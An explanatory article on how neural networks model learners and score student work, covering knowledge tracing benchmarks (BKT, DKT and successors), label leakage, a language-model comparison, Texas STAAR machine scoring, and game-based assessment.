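# Neural networks in education: modelling learners, scoring their work and checking that the results are safe to use

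## What the systems do and what depends on them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns numbers describing a case into a prediction, using arithmetic tuned on past examples. Schools, examination bodies and makers of educational games use these programs mainly to keep a running estimate of what a student knows, so that they can choose a suitable next exercise, and to mark work the student has written, spoken or made. *Deep Learning for Educational Data Science*, a survey of the field by Pinto and Paquette (2024), describes other uses researchers have tried, including predicting who will drop out of a course and detecting when a student is frustrated.

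### How a network learns from examples

A toy network with a single unit predicts whether a student will answer the next algebra question correctly. Its two inputs are the share of recent answers the student got right (0.8) and the number of hints the student asked for (2). The unit multiplies each input by an adjustable number called a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability using a fixed S-shaped curve. With weights of 3 and −0.5 and a constant of −1, the total is 3 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0.4, which gives a probability of about 0.60.

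Training changes the weights. Suppose the student got the question wrong, so the right output was 0. The program moves each weight and the constant a little in the direction that reduces the error. After one step, with a step size of 0.1, the same inputs give a probability of about 0.52. Developers repeat this for thousands of recorded answers, usually going through the whole set many times, and then test the network on records they left out of training.

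A working network has layers of these units, each feeding the next. Pinto and Paquette put the number of adjustable values at anywhere from tens of thousands to billions. The layers build their own combinations of the inputs, so developers do not have to decide in advance which patterns of behaviour matter. But nobody can tell why a student got a particular prediction by looking at a million weights.

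A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, learns in the same way, but its training task is to predict the next word in a stretch of text. After training on enormous amounts of text, it can summarise, translate or comment on an essay without having been trained for each task separately. Samson and Pothong (2025), in *A learning curve?*, a review of AI in UK schools, call such systems general-purpose and older, single-task systems narrow. They find the risks of a narrow system easier to foresee, and they warn that a general-purpose system may attempt a task without doing it reliably. The two categories overlap, since developers can train a language model further on marked essays until it is in effect a single-task scorer.

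### One student, two systems

Ana, an invented student who will graduate from a Texas high school in 2027, encounters both uses. In her algebra practice software, she gets one equation right, a second right after a hint, and a third wrong. The software has a learner model, which turns a record of such interactions into an estimate of what the learner knows (Hooshyar, Azevedo and Yang, 2023, *Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Knowledge*). Here the model is a neural network that takes in the sequence and returns a 45% chance that Ana will solve another equation of the same sort. The designers have written a rule that offers an easier item below 50%, so she gets one. Researchers call this kind of prediction knowledge tracing, or deep knowledge tracing when the predictor is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time.

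An educational game provides data on a player's moves rather than the answers that practice software collects. In AutoThinking, the game Hooshyar and colleagues worked with, the player steers a mouse through a maze by arranging icons for actions, conditions and loops. The player has up to 20 solutions in which to collect 76 pieces of cheese without meeting a cat. The evidence of how well a player understands loops comes from how they build and repair those solutions.

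Ana also sat the English II exam in the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), and typed an essay worth up to three points for developing and organising ideas and two for language conventions. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how such essays are scored. Well before the exam, other students answer the question in a field test and trained people score their answers. Developers then fit the scoring engine to those scores. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that the agency had gathered 3,000 answers, each scored by people in two rounds. The agency then tests the engine on answers it has not yet processed, and requires its scores to match human scores as often as human scorers match one another.

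The engine gives Ana's essay a score and a confidence value, which estimates how likely a human scorer is to give the same mark. The agency sends at least a quarter of all answers to human scorers, including those with low confidence values, often because the answer lies on the border between two marks, and those with unfamiliar vocabulary or signs of being off topic. When a person scores an answer, that person's mark stands. People score every answer on the Spanish-language tests. The agency's account omits the type of model the engine uses, but the engine can go wrong in much the same ways whether or not that model is a neural network.

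### From an action to a decision

*Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) divides systems like these into measurement, model learning and action. In Ana's case, the system records data about what she does, a model makes a prediction from the data, and the prediction leads to a decision about her.

A student's answer may misrepresent what she knows, because she can guess correctly or make a typing mistake. Recording the answer adds other errors. In September 2026 The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students had gained credit after Texas experts reviewed short typed answers, which the scoring engine had not marked. An official gave the example of a student who types "ferst" where the marking rule requires "first". Accuracy can also depend on whose data is collected. Kizilcec and Lee cite work in which detectors of student emotion were more accurate for rural, suburban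 and urban students when the training data came from the same kind of place.

High average accuracy can hide poor predictions for a small group, because a few hundred poorly predicted students barely change the average for a hundred thousand. Some outcomes are also hard to predict, even with detailed data. When hundreds of researchers competed to predict how young people's lives would turn out, using years of survey data, the best model explained only 20% of the variation in high school grades.

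A forecast that a student will fail does not show whether tutoring would help, but Kizilcec and Lee find that people often read such forecasts as statements of cause. In a large experiment in online higher education, Kizilcec and other colleagues used machine learning to choose which form of support each student should get. Their best models did no better for students than giving everyone the same support or assigning it at random. Staff can also make errors when they act on the software's output. A teacher may expect less of a student whom the software has flagged, and an admissions officer who distrusts the software may overrule it only when its output contradicts a stereotype.

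### What rides on the result

The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an American professional body, defines a high-stakes test as one whose results have important, direct consequences for people, programmes or institutions. The stakes depend on how the software is used, so the same essay-scoring engine is low-stakes in a practice tool and high-stakes in a graduation exam. The European Union's AI Act classes several educational uses as high-risk.

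Choosing the next practice item has the lowest stakes. A bad choice wastes a few minutes of Ana's time, and her next answers will usually correct the estimate. She or her teacher can also pick another exercise, provided they know that the software made a choice; Kizilcec and Lee note that some products skip whole modules without notice. The stakes are a little higher for ordinary classroom marks. The 74's *The schools turning to AI to rate students beyond standard grades* (2026) describes tools that the company Legend.org is developing for a consortium of 400 schools, in which software reviews student work first and the teacher sets the final grade. A student who is unhappy with the grade can raise it with that teacher.

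Placement and intervention decisions are harder to undo. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that human rescoring moved seven students at Thomas Jefferson High School from failing the English exam to passing it. Some avoided a remedial class, one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team, and another had room for an extra advanced course. The corrections arrived weeks after the school year had ended. Parents must go through district staff to request a rescore, and the state charges $50 unless the score changes. The school's principal, Ben Jones, doubted that many parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would risk the money.

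The next higher stake is the diploma. Texas students must pass end-of-course exams in Algebra I, biology, English I, English II and US history to graduate, according to PRN Texas' *Texas Promotion Graduation and Credit Requirements*. A committee can let a student graduate after failing the exams in no more than two courses, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Individual Graduation Committees*. A wrong score that produces a third failure therefore makes the student ineligible for this exception until a rescore or retake reverses the failure. The state is dropping the English II requirement from the 2027–28 school year, but it still applies to the classes of 2026 and 2027, including Ana's, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Overview of House Bill 8* (2025).

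School ratings affect the most people. Texas grades schools and districts from A to F, largely on STAAR results, and five failing years in a row at one campus can lead to sanctions up to a state takeover of the district. Districts can appeal a rating, and the September 2026 review raised the grades of nine campuses and five districts without any appeal. ESC Region 13's *STAAR and AI*, a guide from a regional service centre for Texas schools, explains that a higher mark from rescoring counts towards the school's rating only if the request was made within a set window. A later correction changes only the student's record.

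### How widely schools use them

Machine scoring is already routine in American state testing. Ohio switched to it completely in spring 2018, according to the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Machine Scoring Questions and Answers* (2026). In Texas, computers score roughly three-quarters of written answers. New Jersey introduced a new test in spring 2026 that combines adaptive questions with machine-scored writing. Government Technology reported that people still check answers the engine flags as unusual or borderline. According to the company newsletter ClassCloud, the expected machine-only share there is about 75%, down from about 90% of essays a year earlier.

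Teachers' own use is more limited. In the OECD's 2024 survey, 36% of teachers on average had used AI in their work. The OECD's *Teaching for today's world* adds that only a quarter of those users, or about one teacher in eleven, had used it to review data on student participation or performance. Euronews reported in 2025 that 39% of AI-using teachers in the European Union used it to adjust the difficulty of materials automatically and 26% to assess or mark work. These shares have probably risen since. Pinto and Paquette judged in 2024 that deep learning models of learners had mostly stayed in university laboratories and had yet to reach large numbers of students.

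### Measuring mistakes

Suppose software flags students who are likely to fail, and six students in a class of 30 will. It flags seven students and is right about four. The other three would have passed, so they are false positives, and the two failing students it missed are false negatives. The software wrongly flagged three of the 24 students who would pass (12.5%) and missed a third of those who needed help. Lowering the threshold for a flag would catch more of the six but also add false alarms. The labels depend on which result counts as positive. On a pass-fail exam, the positive result is a pass, so an able student who falls below the pass mark is a false negative.

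Reliability is the consistency of marking. If two teachers separately mark the same 20 essays and agree on 18, the marking is fairly reliable. If they agree on only nine, a student's mark depends heavily on who marked the essay. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) recommends using the standard error of measurement alongside reliability. It works like the margin of error in an opinion poll, and it matters most for students close to a pass mark, where a small error can change the outcome.

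Validity is how well the evidence supports the way people interpret and use a score. A program that marked essays by counting words would give the same essay the same mark every time, but the mark would be poor evidence of good writing. For a student who is new to English, a mathematics test full of long word problems may partly measure reading. The National Research Council asks for separate evidence for each use of a test, so evidence that a quiz works well for finding students who need help does not justify using it to withhold diplomas.

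AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a model ranks cases. Suppose a model gives five students these chances of answering the next question correctly: 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for three who then get it right, and 0.5 and 0.2 for two who get it wrong. There are six ways to pair a successful student with an unsuccessful one. The successful student has the higher number in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving all five probabilities would make them misleadingly low without changing the AUC. A good AUC therefore doesn't guarantee that a rule such as "below 50%, offer an easier item" will work well for a student.

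### Stand-ins for learning

Each of these measures compares a prediction with a target, and the target is seldom learning itself. *Artificial intelligence in educational assessment*, by Gardner, O'Leary and Yuan, describes two terms for this problem from Ellis Page, who proposed marking essays by computer in 1966. A "trin" is an intrinsic quality such as fluency, and a "prox" is a countable sign of it, such as essay length. A scoring engine weights its proxies to reproduce human scores. But the human score is also a stand-in for writing skill, based on one essay written on one day.

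The writing specialist William Condon objects that agreement with human scorers proves little, because people read to understand while the engine matches patterns. For an exam agency that wants to replace some of its scorers, though, their marks are the right comparison, and averaging the marks of several scorers reduces the effect of individual quirks. But if the scorers share a blind spot, the engine will reproduce it. Chief Justice Scott Brister described the same difficulty in July 2025, when ruling against Texas districts that had challenged automated scoring. Brister wrote that rescoring can establish whether the engine and a human agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right.

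A student's next answer has a similar weakness as a prediction target. Pinto and Paquette treat accurate prediction as a proxy for how well a model has simulated learning, which is reasonable if right answers come from understanding, but they may come from memory. Ana could solve the next five equations by copying the steps of a worked example and still be unable to set one up from a word problem a month later. A model that predicted all five answers would look perfect in testing, but its developers would have no evidence about what she could do a month later.

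## Benchmark tests of models that track what a student knows

Researchers usually test a learner model on students whose records they left out of training. The model predicts whether each answer will be correct from the student's earlier answers, and researchers score the predictions by AUC. Many of the records come from ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor for American schools. Since 2015 researchers have argued about how much better neural networks do on these tests than Bayesian knowledge tracing, an older method with four parameters per skill, and why.

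### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced the older method, Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), in 1994. It treats a skill as something a student either has or hasn't learned, and keeps a running probability, p, that she has learned it. The survey *Knowledge Tracing* (Abdelrahman, Wang and Nunes, 2022) lists its four parameters. The prior is the chance that a student knows the skill before practising. T is the chance that she learns it at any one attempt, S is the chance that she slips (gets a question wrong although she knows the skill), and G is the chance that she guesses right without knowing it.

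After each answer the program revises p by Bayes' rule:

- after a right answer, p′ = p(1 − S) / [p(1 − S) + (1 − p)G]
- after a wrong answer, p′ = pS / [pS + (1 − p)(1 − G)]

It then allows for the chance that the student learned the skill from the attempt, so the new p is p′ + (1 − p′)T. The predicted chance of a right answer to the next question is p(1 − S) + (1 − p)G.

Suppose Ana starts on a new skill, finding the slope of a line, with a prior of 0.4, a slip rate of 0.1, a guess rate of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.15. She gets the first question right. The revised probability that she knows the skill is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the learning step raises it to 0.79. A second right answer raises the estimate to about 0.95, a common threshold for ending practice. If she then got a third question wrong, the estimate would drop to 0.76.

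If the questions were multiple choice and the guess rate were 0.4, the same two right answers would raise Ana's estimate only to 0.84, and she would need two more to pass 0.95. Setting the guess rate too low will therefore end practice early for some students who have not learned the skill.

Standard BKT does not model forgetting. It also gives every student the same prior and the same learning rate, so it can underestimate strong students and overestimate weak ones, as Abdelrahman and colleagues note. It runs a separate calculation for each skill, so Ana's success with fractions does not change its estimate of her skill with decimals. But its parameters are easy to interpret. A low learning rate for one skill, for example, suggests that the exercises for it are not working. Tutoring systems still use BKT, according to *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026).

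### Deep knowledge tracing and its successors

*Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Piech, Bassen and colleagues, 2015) replaced the four parameters with a recurrent neural network. The method, deep knowledge tracing (DKT), works in four steps.

1. The program turns each answer into a list of zeros with a single 1 in it. The list has two positions per skill, one for wrong and one for right. With three skills, a wrong answer on the second skill puts the 1 in position 2 and a right answer puts it in position 5.
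2. The network combines this list, x, with its hidden state, h, a list of numbers that carries information forward from earlier answers. In the simplest version, the new state is h(t) = tanh(A·x(t) + B·h(t−1) + b), where A, B and b hold adjustable weights and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1.
3. A last layer turns the hidden state into one probability per skill, the chance that the student would answer a question on that skill correctly.
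4. In training, the program looks up the probability for the skill that the next question tested and compares it with the student's actual answer. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what happened. If the network put the chance of a right answer at 0.8, the loss is 0.22 when the student is right and 1.61 when she is wrong. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss.

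Piech and colleagues used 200 hidden numbers. In *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) calculated that, with 50 skills, this makes roughly 250,000 adjustable weights, against 200 parameters for BKT. The extra weights let the network learn links between skills and the effects of recent answers without anyone specifying them. But the hidden state does not directly show a student's mastery of a skill, as *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) points out, so in practice people treat the output probabilities as if they were estimates of mastery. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (2022) describes one way to use those outputs, which is to choose the exercises expected to raise the average predicted chance of success the most.

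Later models changed how the network stores a student's history. A dynamic key-value memory network (DKVMN) keeps two tables. One has a fixed row for each hidden concept, and the other holds the student's current state on each concept. To predict an answer, the network measures how closely the question matches each concept and uses those matches as weights when reading the student's state. After the student answers, it partly erases and rewrites the state on those concepts. The network learns the concepts itself, and they may not match anything in a curriculum. Ding and Larson (2021), in *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing*, compared a question that had one skill label with another that had the same label plus a second. They expected the second question to activate every memory location that the first did, but it did not.

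Self-attentive knowledge tracing (SAKT) weighs all the earlier answers directly for each prediction, so information from 60 questions ago does not have to pass through 60 updates of a hidden state. Attentive knowledge tracing (AKT) also gives older answers less weight, to imitate forgetting, and gives each question its own difficulty. *Enhancing Knowledge Tracing through Leakage-Free and Recency-Aware Embeddings* (Badran and Preisach, 2025) tested both models and DKT on ASSISTments records from 2009–10. AKT had an AUC of 0.73, while DKT and SAKT both had about 0.70, so attention alone did not improve predictions on those records.

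### The 2015 result and its critics

Piech and colleagues reported much higher figures. On the same year's ASSISTments records, DKT had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier result, a gain of 25%. On 1.4 million answers from Khan Academy, a free online learning site, DKT scored 0.85 and BKT 0.68. A baseline that predicted the average success rate for each exercise scored 0.63.

Several groups re-examined the claim within a year. According to Ding and Larson, Xiong and colleagues discovered duplicate records in the ASSISTments file. *Back to the basics* (Wilson, Karklin and colleagues, 2016) explains that the duplicates came from questions that tested several skills, because the file repeated the student's answer for each skill. The repeats made up about a quarter of the rows. DKT processes all skills in one sequence, so it often had to "predict" an answer it had just received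 as input. BKT handles each skill separately, so it gained nothing from the repeats.

Wilson and colleagues removed the repeats and compared DKT with item response theory, a method from the 1950s that gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and predicts success from the difference between them. DKT lost its advantage, and some version of item response theory did at least as well on all three data sets. The comparison was uneven, though, because training DKT on individual questions took too much computing on the two larger data sets. There, DKT used broader labels, while item response theory had a difficulty estimate for each question. Most of the team worked for Knewton, an adaptive learning company that supplied one of the data sets.

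DKT was ahead in other comparisons without the repeats. Ding and Larson report 0.82 for DKT and 0.63 for BKT on the version of the 2009–10 records that Xiong's team cleaned. Performance factors analysis (PFA), a simple regression on counts of a student's right and wrong answers for each skill, scored 0.73. On another version of the same year's records, DKT scored 0.75 and PFA 0.73, and on records from 2014–15 the scores were 0.70 and 0.69. The size of DKT's lead over PFA therefore depends heavily on which rows a researcher keeps.

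Khajah and colleagues found a different problem, in the scoring. When they ran ordinary BKT on the ASSISTments records, they got an AUC of 0.73, well above the 0.67 that Piech and colleagues had reported. They suspect that the earlier team had averaged BKT's AUC across skills but pooled all the answers for DKT. Pooling usually gives a higher figure because it also gives a model credit for predicting which skills are easier. For example, a model might ignore differences between students and always predict a 90% chance of a right answer on one skill and 40% on another. Its AUC within each skill is 0.5, because every answer gets the same prediction. If those predictions match the actual share of right answers and the two skills have equal numbers of answers, its pooled AUC is 0.77.

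They then asked what DKT captured that BKT missed, and added three features to BKT: forgetting, differences in student ability, and automatic grouping of exercises into skills. On the ASSISTments records, adding forgetting alone raised BKT to 0.83. By their account, the scoring explained about a third of the original gap and forgetting about half, which left a difference of 0.03. Across four data sets, the extended BKT matched DKT on average. It scored higher on simulated students (0.80 against 0.75), slightly higher on Spanish exercises (0.85 against 0.84) and slightly lower on an engineering course (0.75 against 0.76). Extending BKT took much expert work on its weaknesses, which DKT did not need. The automatic grouping can also replace skills that teachers recognise with groups that they don't.

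Later studies have not found a single best model. *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (Gervet, Koedinger and colleagues, 2020) describes the early results as contradictory. *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model* (Vie and Kashima, 2023) shows that the last layer of DKT has almost the same formula as item response theory, except that the student's ability changes with each answer. In its test on ASSISTments records, a regression on the question, its skills and the student's past successes and failures scored 0.75, and DKT scored 0.70. On a small set of 536 students doing fraction problems, the best model combined a recurrent network with those same inputs. These results suggest that the choice of inputs often matters as much as the choice of network.

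### When one answer carries several labels

Deleting duplicate rows does not fully solve the problem that Xiong's team found, because the developers of many networks create duplicates themselves. To make better use of scarce data, they often split a question that tests two skills, such as "4 − 2 + 3 = ?", into one step for addition and one for subtraction, with the same right or wrong mark on both. At the second step the network can copy the mark from the first, which researchers call label leakage. Copying cannot help in a classroom, where the student has not yet answered the question.

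To measure the damage, Badran and Preisach duplicated every skill in the 2009–10 ASSISTments records, so that every question carried at least two labels, and left the students' answers unchanged. DKT's scores rose abnormally high during training. The researchers then tested DKT and AKT under realistic conditions, with a separate prediction for each skill and no access to the current answer. DKT's AUC fell from 0.70 on the original labels to 0.63 on the doubled ones, and AKT's fell from 0.73 to 0.64, because both networks had learned to rely on copying answers between a question's labels.

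The remedy is to replace the mark with a neutral "masked" symbol on every step of a question except the last. With masking, DKT scored 0.72 on both versions of the records and AKT scored 0.75 or slightly more. Masking improved the scores even on the original records, which average only 1.2 skills per question, so even mild leakage had somewhat reduced the networks' accuracy.

The balance of right and wrong answers can also distort a comparison. In the three data sets that Wilson and colleagues used, 55%, 65% and 89% of the answers were right. On the third, a program that always predicted success would be 89% accurate but would never identify a student in difficulty. Its AUC would be only 0.5, which is a good reason to prefer AUC to accuracy. When right answers are that common, even a model with a good AUC may miss most of the wrong ones if the software acts only when the predicted chance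 of a right answer is below 50%.

### What the networks track

Ding and Larson examined DKT's hidden state to see whether it tracks individual skills. For each of three skills, they gave the network the record of an imaginary student who answered 100 questions in a row correctly. The hidden state ended up nearly the same each time. After 20 correct answers on any of the three skills, the network also predicted success on most other skills. Ding and Larson concluded that DKT mainly tracks general ability and retains little information about which skill the student practised.

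Two further tests support the same conclusion. In the first, a network with random internal weights, of which only the last layer was trained, scored 0.79 on the cleaned ASSISTments records, against 0.82 for the fully trained version. The second test reordered the records so that questions on different skills were spread out, but kept the order within each skill. This reordering doesn't change BKT's predictions, but DKT's score fell to 0.72. Some of DKT's original accuracy must therefore have come from runs of similar answers, which can reflect a student's mood or attention as well as her knowledge.

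A network that tracks general ability can still predict answers well, because strong students tend to do well at most things. It is less useful for deciding what a student should practise next, because someone who is good at algebra but weak at geometry needs a separate estimate for each. In *Modifying Deep Knowledge Tracing for Multi-step Problems*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that deep knowledge tracing (DKT) predicts recorded answers quite accurately but often gives inconsistent estimates for individual skills in live use. They attribute this to the standard loss function, which at each training step corrects only the output for the skill that comes next.

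Some predictions also change in the wrong direction. Ding and Larson found that a right answer sometimes lowered the predicted chance of success on other skills, often just as the student switched topic. A variant called DKT+ adds penalties to the loss for sudden jumps in predictions and for predictions that disagree with the student's latest answer.

A model's estimate that a student knows a skill can reasonably rise after a wrong answer. Under the BKT settings in the first example, a wrong answer raises the estimate from 10% to 16%, because BKT includes a chance that the student learned from the attempt. It is harder to justify lowering the estimate after a right answer on the same skill.

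### A language model against DKT

Many new tutoring products rely on a large language model and have no separate learner model. *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could do the same job as DKT. The study used Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model from Meta with eight billion weights, because earlier studies had found it relatively good at adapting to students. Both systems predicted the answers of 724 ASSISTments students whose records they had not trained on.

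The language model received each student's history as text, listing the question number, the name of the skill and whether the answer was right. It predicted the result of the next question by replying with a 1 or a 0, and the researchers calculated a probability from how likely it was to output each digit. They tested the model first without further training and then after fine-tuning (further training) on other students' records.

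| | DKT | Llama 3 8B as supplied | Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Share of wrong answers it predicted | 64% | 20% | 64% |
| Updates in the wrong direction | 41% | 50% | 45% |
| Average change in an estimate between attempts | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Training time | 51 seconds | none | 198 hours |

Before fine-tuning, the language model predicted success for almost everyone. Its accuracy was 64%, compared with 59% for always predicting success. Fine-tuning corrected much of this but made the estimates unstable. When one student answered three questions in a row correctly on multiplying and dividing integers, the fine-tuned model's estimate rose, dropped to 50% and then climbed back to 85%.

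By Hooshyar and colleagues' own measure, 41% of DKT's updates went in the wrong direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance, though they describe the updates as stable and generally in the right direction. The measure somewhat overstates the problem because it counts every rise in an estimate after a wrong answer as an error. Even so, a teacher watching DKT's estimates change after each question would often be puzzled.

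The result is good evidence against using this language model, in this way, as a learner model, but weak evidence about language models in general. Llama 3 8B was small even for 2024, when it was released, and the researchers fine-tuned only a small set of added weights. The model also never received the text of the questions, so it could not use its main strength. Hooshyar and colleagues cite work by Li and others in which two stronger models, GPT-4 and GLM-4, matched specialised networks at predicting the next answer when given descriptions of the questions. That work did not check whether the estimates stayed coherent over a long series of answers. Models have improved enormously since 2024, so this result is a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 would score. The computing required may be the more lasting objection. DKT trained in under a minute on a single modest graphics processor,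 while fine-tuning the language model took more than eight days on two of the most expensive ones.

Hooshyar and colleagues prefer to combine a specialised learner model, which keeps the estimates of what a student knows, with a language model, which writes the explanations. They also suggest building teacher-written rules into deep knowledge tracing (DKT) itself.

### Students new to a skill

A learner model has the least data to work with when a student starts a new skill. Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, repeated a 2021 study of this problem on newer ASSISTments records, from 2019 to 2024. They calculated the AUC separately for each attempt, using the four most-practised skills and the 4,743 students who had attempted at least eight questions on a skill.

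| Attempt at the skill | BKT | PFA | DKT | DKVMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 2nd | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3rd | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 8th | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

BKT and PFA do no better than guessing on a student's first attempt at a skill. They give every student the same starting estimate for that skill, so they cannot rank one above another. The neural networks can use the student's answers on other skills. Their lead falls to about 0.03 by the third attempt and about 0.02 by the eighth. The 2021 study had found the same pattern in records from 2009.

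This fits what Ding and Larson found inside DKT. An estimate of general ability helps most before there is evidence about the particular skill, and it adds less as that evidence builds up. A simpler alternative, BKT with a separate starting point for each student, might therefore close much of the gap, but Zhang and colleagues tested only the standard version. The networks' early lead is useful for software that decides on the first question whether a student can skip a topic, but it matters much less if every student does a dozen questions per topic anyway.

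Scores also varied with the type of question. DKT scored 0.81 on questions where students typed the answer, 0.71 where they selected all the correct options and 0.70 where they chose one. Guessing may explain part of the drop. None of the four models reached 0.60 on questions that asked students to put items in order, but there were only four such questions. The overall averages may also hide differences between groups of students, which the study did not examine.

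### A test outside the practice software

All of these studies score a model on answers given inside the practice software. In *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing*, Scruggs, Baker and McLaren (2019) checked the estimates against a separate test. They said they knew of no earlier study that had done so for DKT or its successors. The 598 sixth-grade students from five schools in the north-eastern United States worked through 36 or 48 problems on decimals, then took a 43-question test on the same four skills.

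DKT predicts success on questions but does not directly estimate a student's skills, so the researchers averaged its predicted chance of success over all the practice questions the student had attempted on each skill. They did the same for DKVMN, PFA and BKT, and also tried the usual final estimates from PFA and BKT. The table gives the correlation of each estimate with the test score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

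| Estimate | Ordering decimals | Placing on a number line | Completing a sequence | Adding decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT, average | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| DKVMN, average | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| PFA, average | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| BKT, average | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| PFA, final | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| BKT, final | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

The networks beat BKT's final estimate on most of the skills. But PFA, a simple regression, did about as well as DKT once the researchers averaged its predictions as they had DKT's. Most of the improvement came from the averaging. The comparison doesn't include the percentage of practice questions each student got right as a baseline, so it is hard to tell how much any of the models added.

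Final estimates did badly partly because they bunch at the extremes. For three of the four skills, almost every student finished practice with an estimate close to 0 or 1, while very few got all or none of the test questions right. A student who reaches 0.95 after a long struggle ends with the same estimate as one who reaches it in two questions, but is more likely to score poorly on a test. Scruggs and colleagues cite earlier work in which BKT overestimated later test scores, especially for students who had needed a lot of extra practice. The average estimate still reflects the struggle because it includes the low estimates from earlier in practice.

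Even the best correlation, 0.72, accounts for only about half of the variation in test scores, and the correlation for completing a sequence accounts for about an eighth. Only four test questions covered that skill, so its scores were bound to be unreliable. The test was also a fairly undemanding check, because it came straight after practice and covered the same material.

### From the next answer to knowledge

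When training and test records are properly separated, a high AUC means the model has found patterns that carry over to new students using the same software. That may be enough to choose between two practice questions of different difficulty.

Two models can make the same prediction about a student's next answer but disagree about whether she has mastered the skill, so accurate predictions are not enough to certify mastery. Suppose one BKT model puts the chance that Ana knows how to find a slope at 95%, with a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 20%. Another puts it at 84%, with a slip rate of 5% and a guess rate of 40%. Both predict that she has about an 86% chance of getting the next question right, so her answer will hardly help to choose between them, yet only the first would let her stop practising. Longer records help, but not always enough. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics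 model* examines the same problem for the rate at which students forget, and reports that researchers can recover the exact rate when they design the pattern of practice, but not from ordinary observational records.

Predicting students' answers accurately does not show which exercise would help a student most. Benchmark records contain only the exercises that students did, often in an order that a teacher or the software chose, so a model can predict those answers very well and still recommend an exercise that teaches the student nothing.

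## Studies of learners in educational games

Most moves in a game are neither right nor wrong, so researchers who want to use them to measure a skill have to decide which moves count as evidence of that skill. They then need to check their measurements against a test outside the game.

### From a log to a measurement

Engage is a game that teaches computing to American students aged 11 to 13. In one part, the player starts a lift by setting tiles to represent a number in binary. If there are five tiles, they are worth 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. To make 20, a player might switch on the 16 and then the 8, see a total of 24, switch the 8 off and try the 4. Because the game displays the running total, a player who does not understand binary can still start the lift by flipping tiles until the right number comes up.

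It takes four steps to turn this kind of play into a measurement.

1. The game logs each event, such as a flipped tile or a run of the lift's program.
2. Researchers summarise the events as features, which are numbers that a model can use. For Engage, Min, Frankosky and colleagues (2020), in *DeepStealth*, list four from their earlier work: tile flips, double flips (switching a tile and immediately switching it back), program runs, and time spent on the programming screen.
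3. A model turns the features into an estimate of how well the player understands binary numbers.
4. The researchers compare the estimates with scores on a separate test of binary numbers.

Choosing features takes judgement. A double flip late in the game suggests that a player is guessing, but early on it may be a sensible way to find out what a tile is worth. Researchers need the outside test to check whether they judged well. Without it, the estimate may reflect little more than skill at the game.

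### Sorting strategies without an answer key

Early studies used problem-solving simulations rather than games. Stevens, Ikeda and colleagues (1999), in *Artificial neural network-based performance assessments*, trained networks on the sequences of actions people took in two tasks, high school genetics and managing medical patients. The researchers gave the networks no description of a good solution. The networks sorted the sequences into groups that matched experts' independent ratings well.

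Vendlinski and Stevens (2000), in *The Use of Artificial Neural Nets (ANN) to Help Evaluate Student Problem Solving Strategies*, explain how the sorting works. In one genetics problem, students had to identify a fictional girl's biological parents by choosing from 53 menu items, such as test results. The software turned each attempt into a list of numbers. Each position in the list stood for a menu item and held the number of the item the student opened next. For example, a student who started with item 10 and then opened item 3 had a 10 in position 1 and a 3 in position 10. The network treated each list as a point in space and moved a fixed number of markers until each sat in the middle of a cluster of similar attempts.

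The network was trained twice on 642 successful attempts and produced 25 groups. The two versions differed on only six of 1,571 attempts, which is excellent reliability. The groups may still have had little meaning, because the network measured distances between item numbers, which are only labels. It therefore treated a move to item 3 as closer to a move to item 4 than to a move to item 40.

On a chemistry problem, the same method produced groups that showed little about students' strategies. The researchers then replaced every item number with a 1, which kept the record of what a student had looked at but dropped the order. The new groups were easier to interpret but less stable. When the researchers retrained the network, about 60% of attempts were still grouped with the same other attempts. Training a second network on the stable cases raised the figure to 87%. In one of the second network's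 groups, students tried an unknown substance with 13 different salts (63 attempts). In another, they did a flame test first and then needed only two salts (41 attempts).

In *Exploring alternative models of complex patient management with artificial neural networks*, Casillas, Clyman and colleagues (2000) compared a network's groups of performances with ratings from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which tests American doctors. Performances rated 7 or 8 out of 8 ended up close together. But other groups contained ratings from 1 to 8, and in those groups separately trained networks agreed less than 60% of the time. A score based on group membership would therefore have worked for the best candidates but failed for many others, including some near any plausible pass mark.

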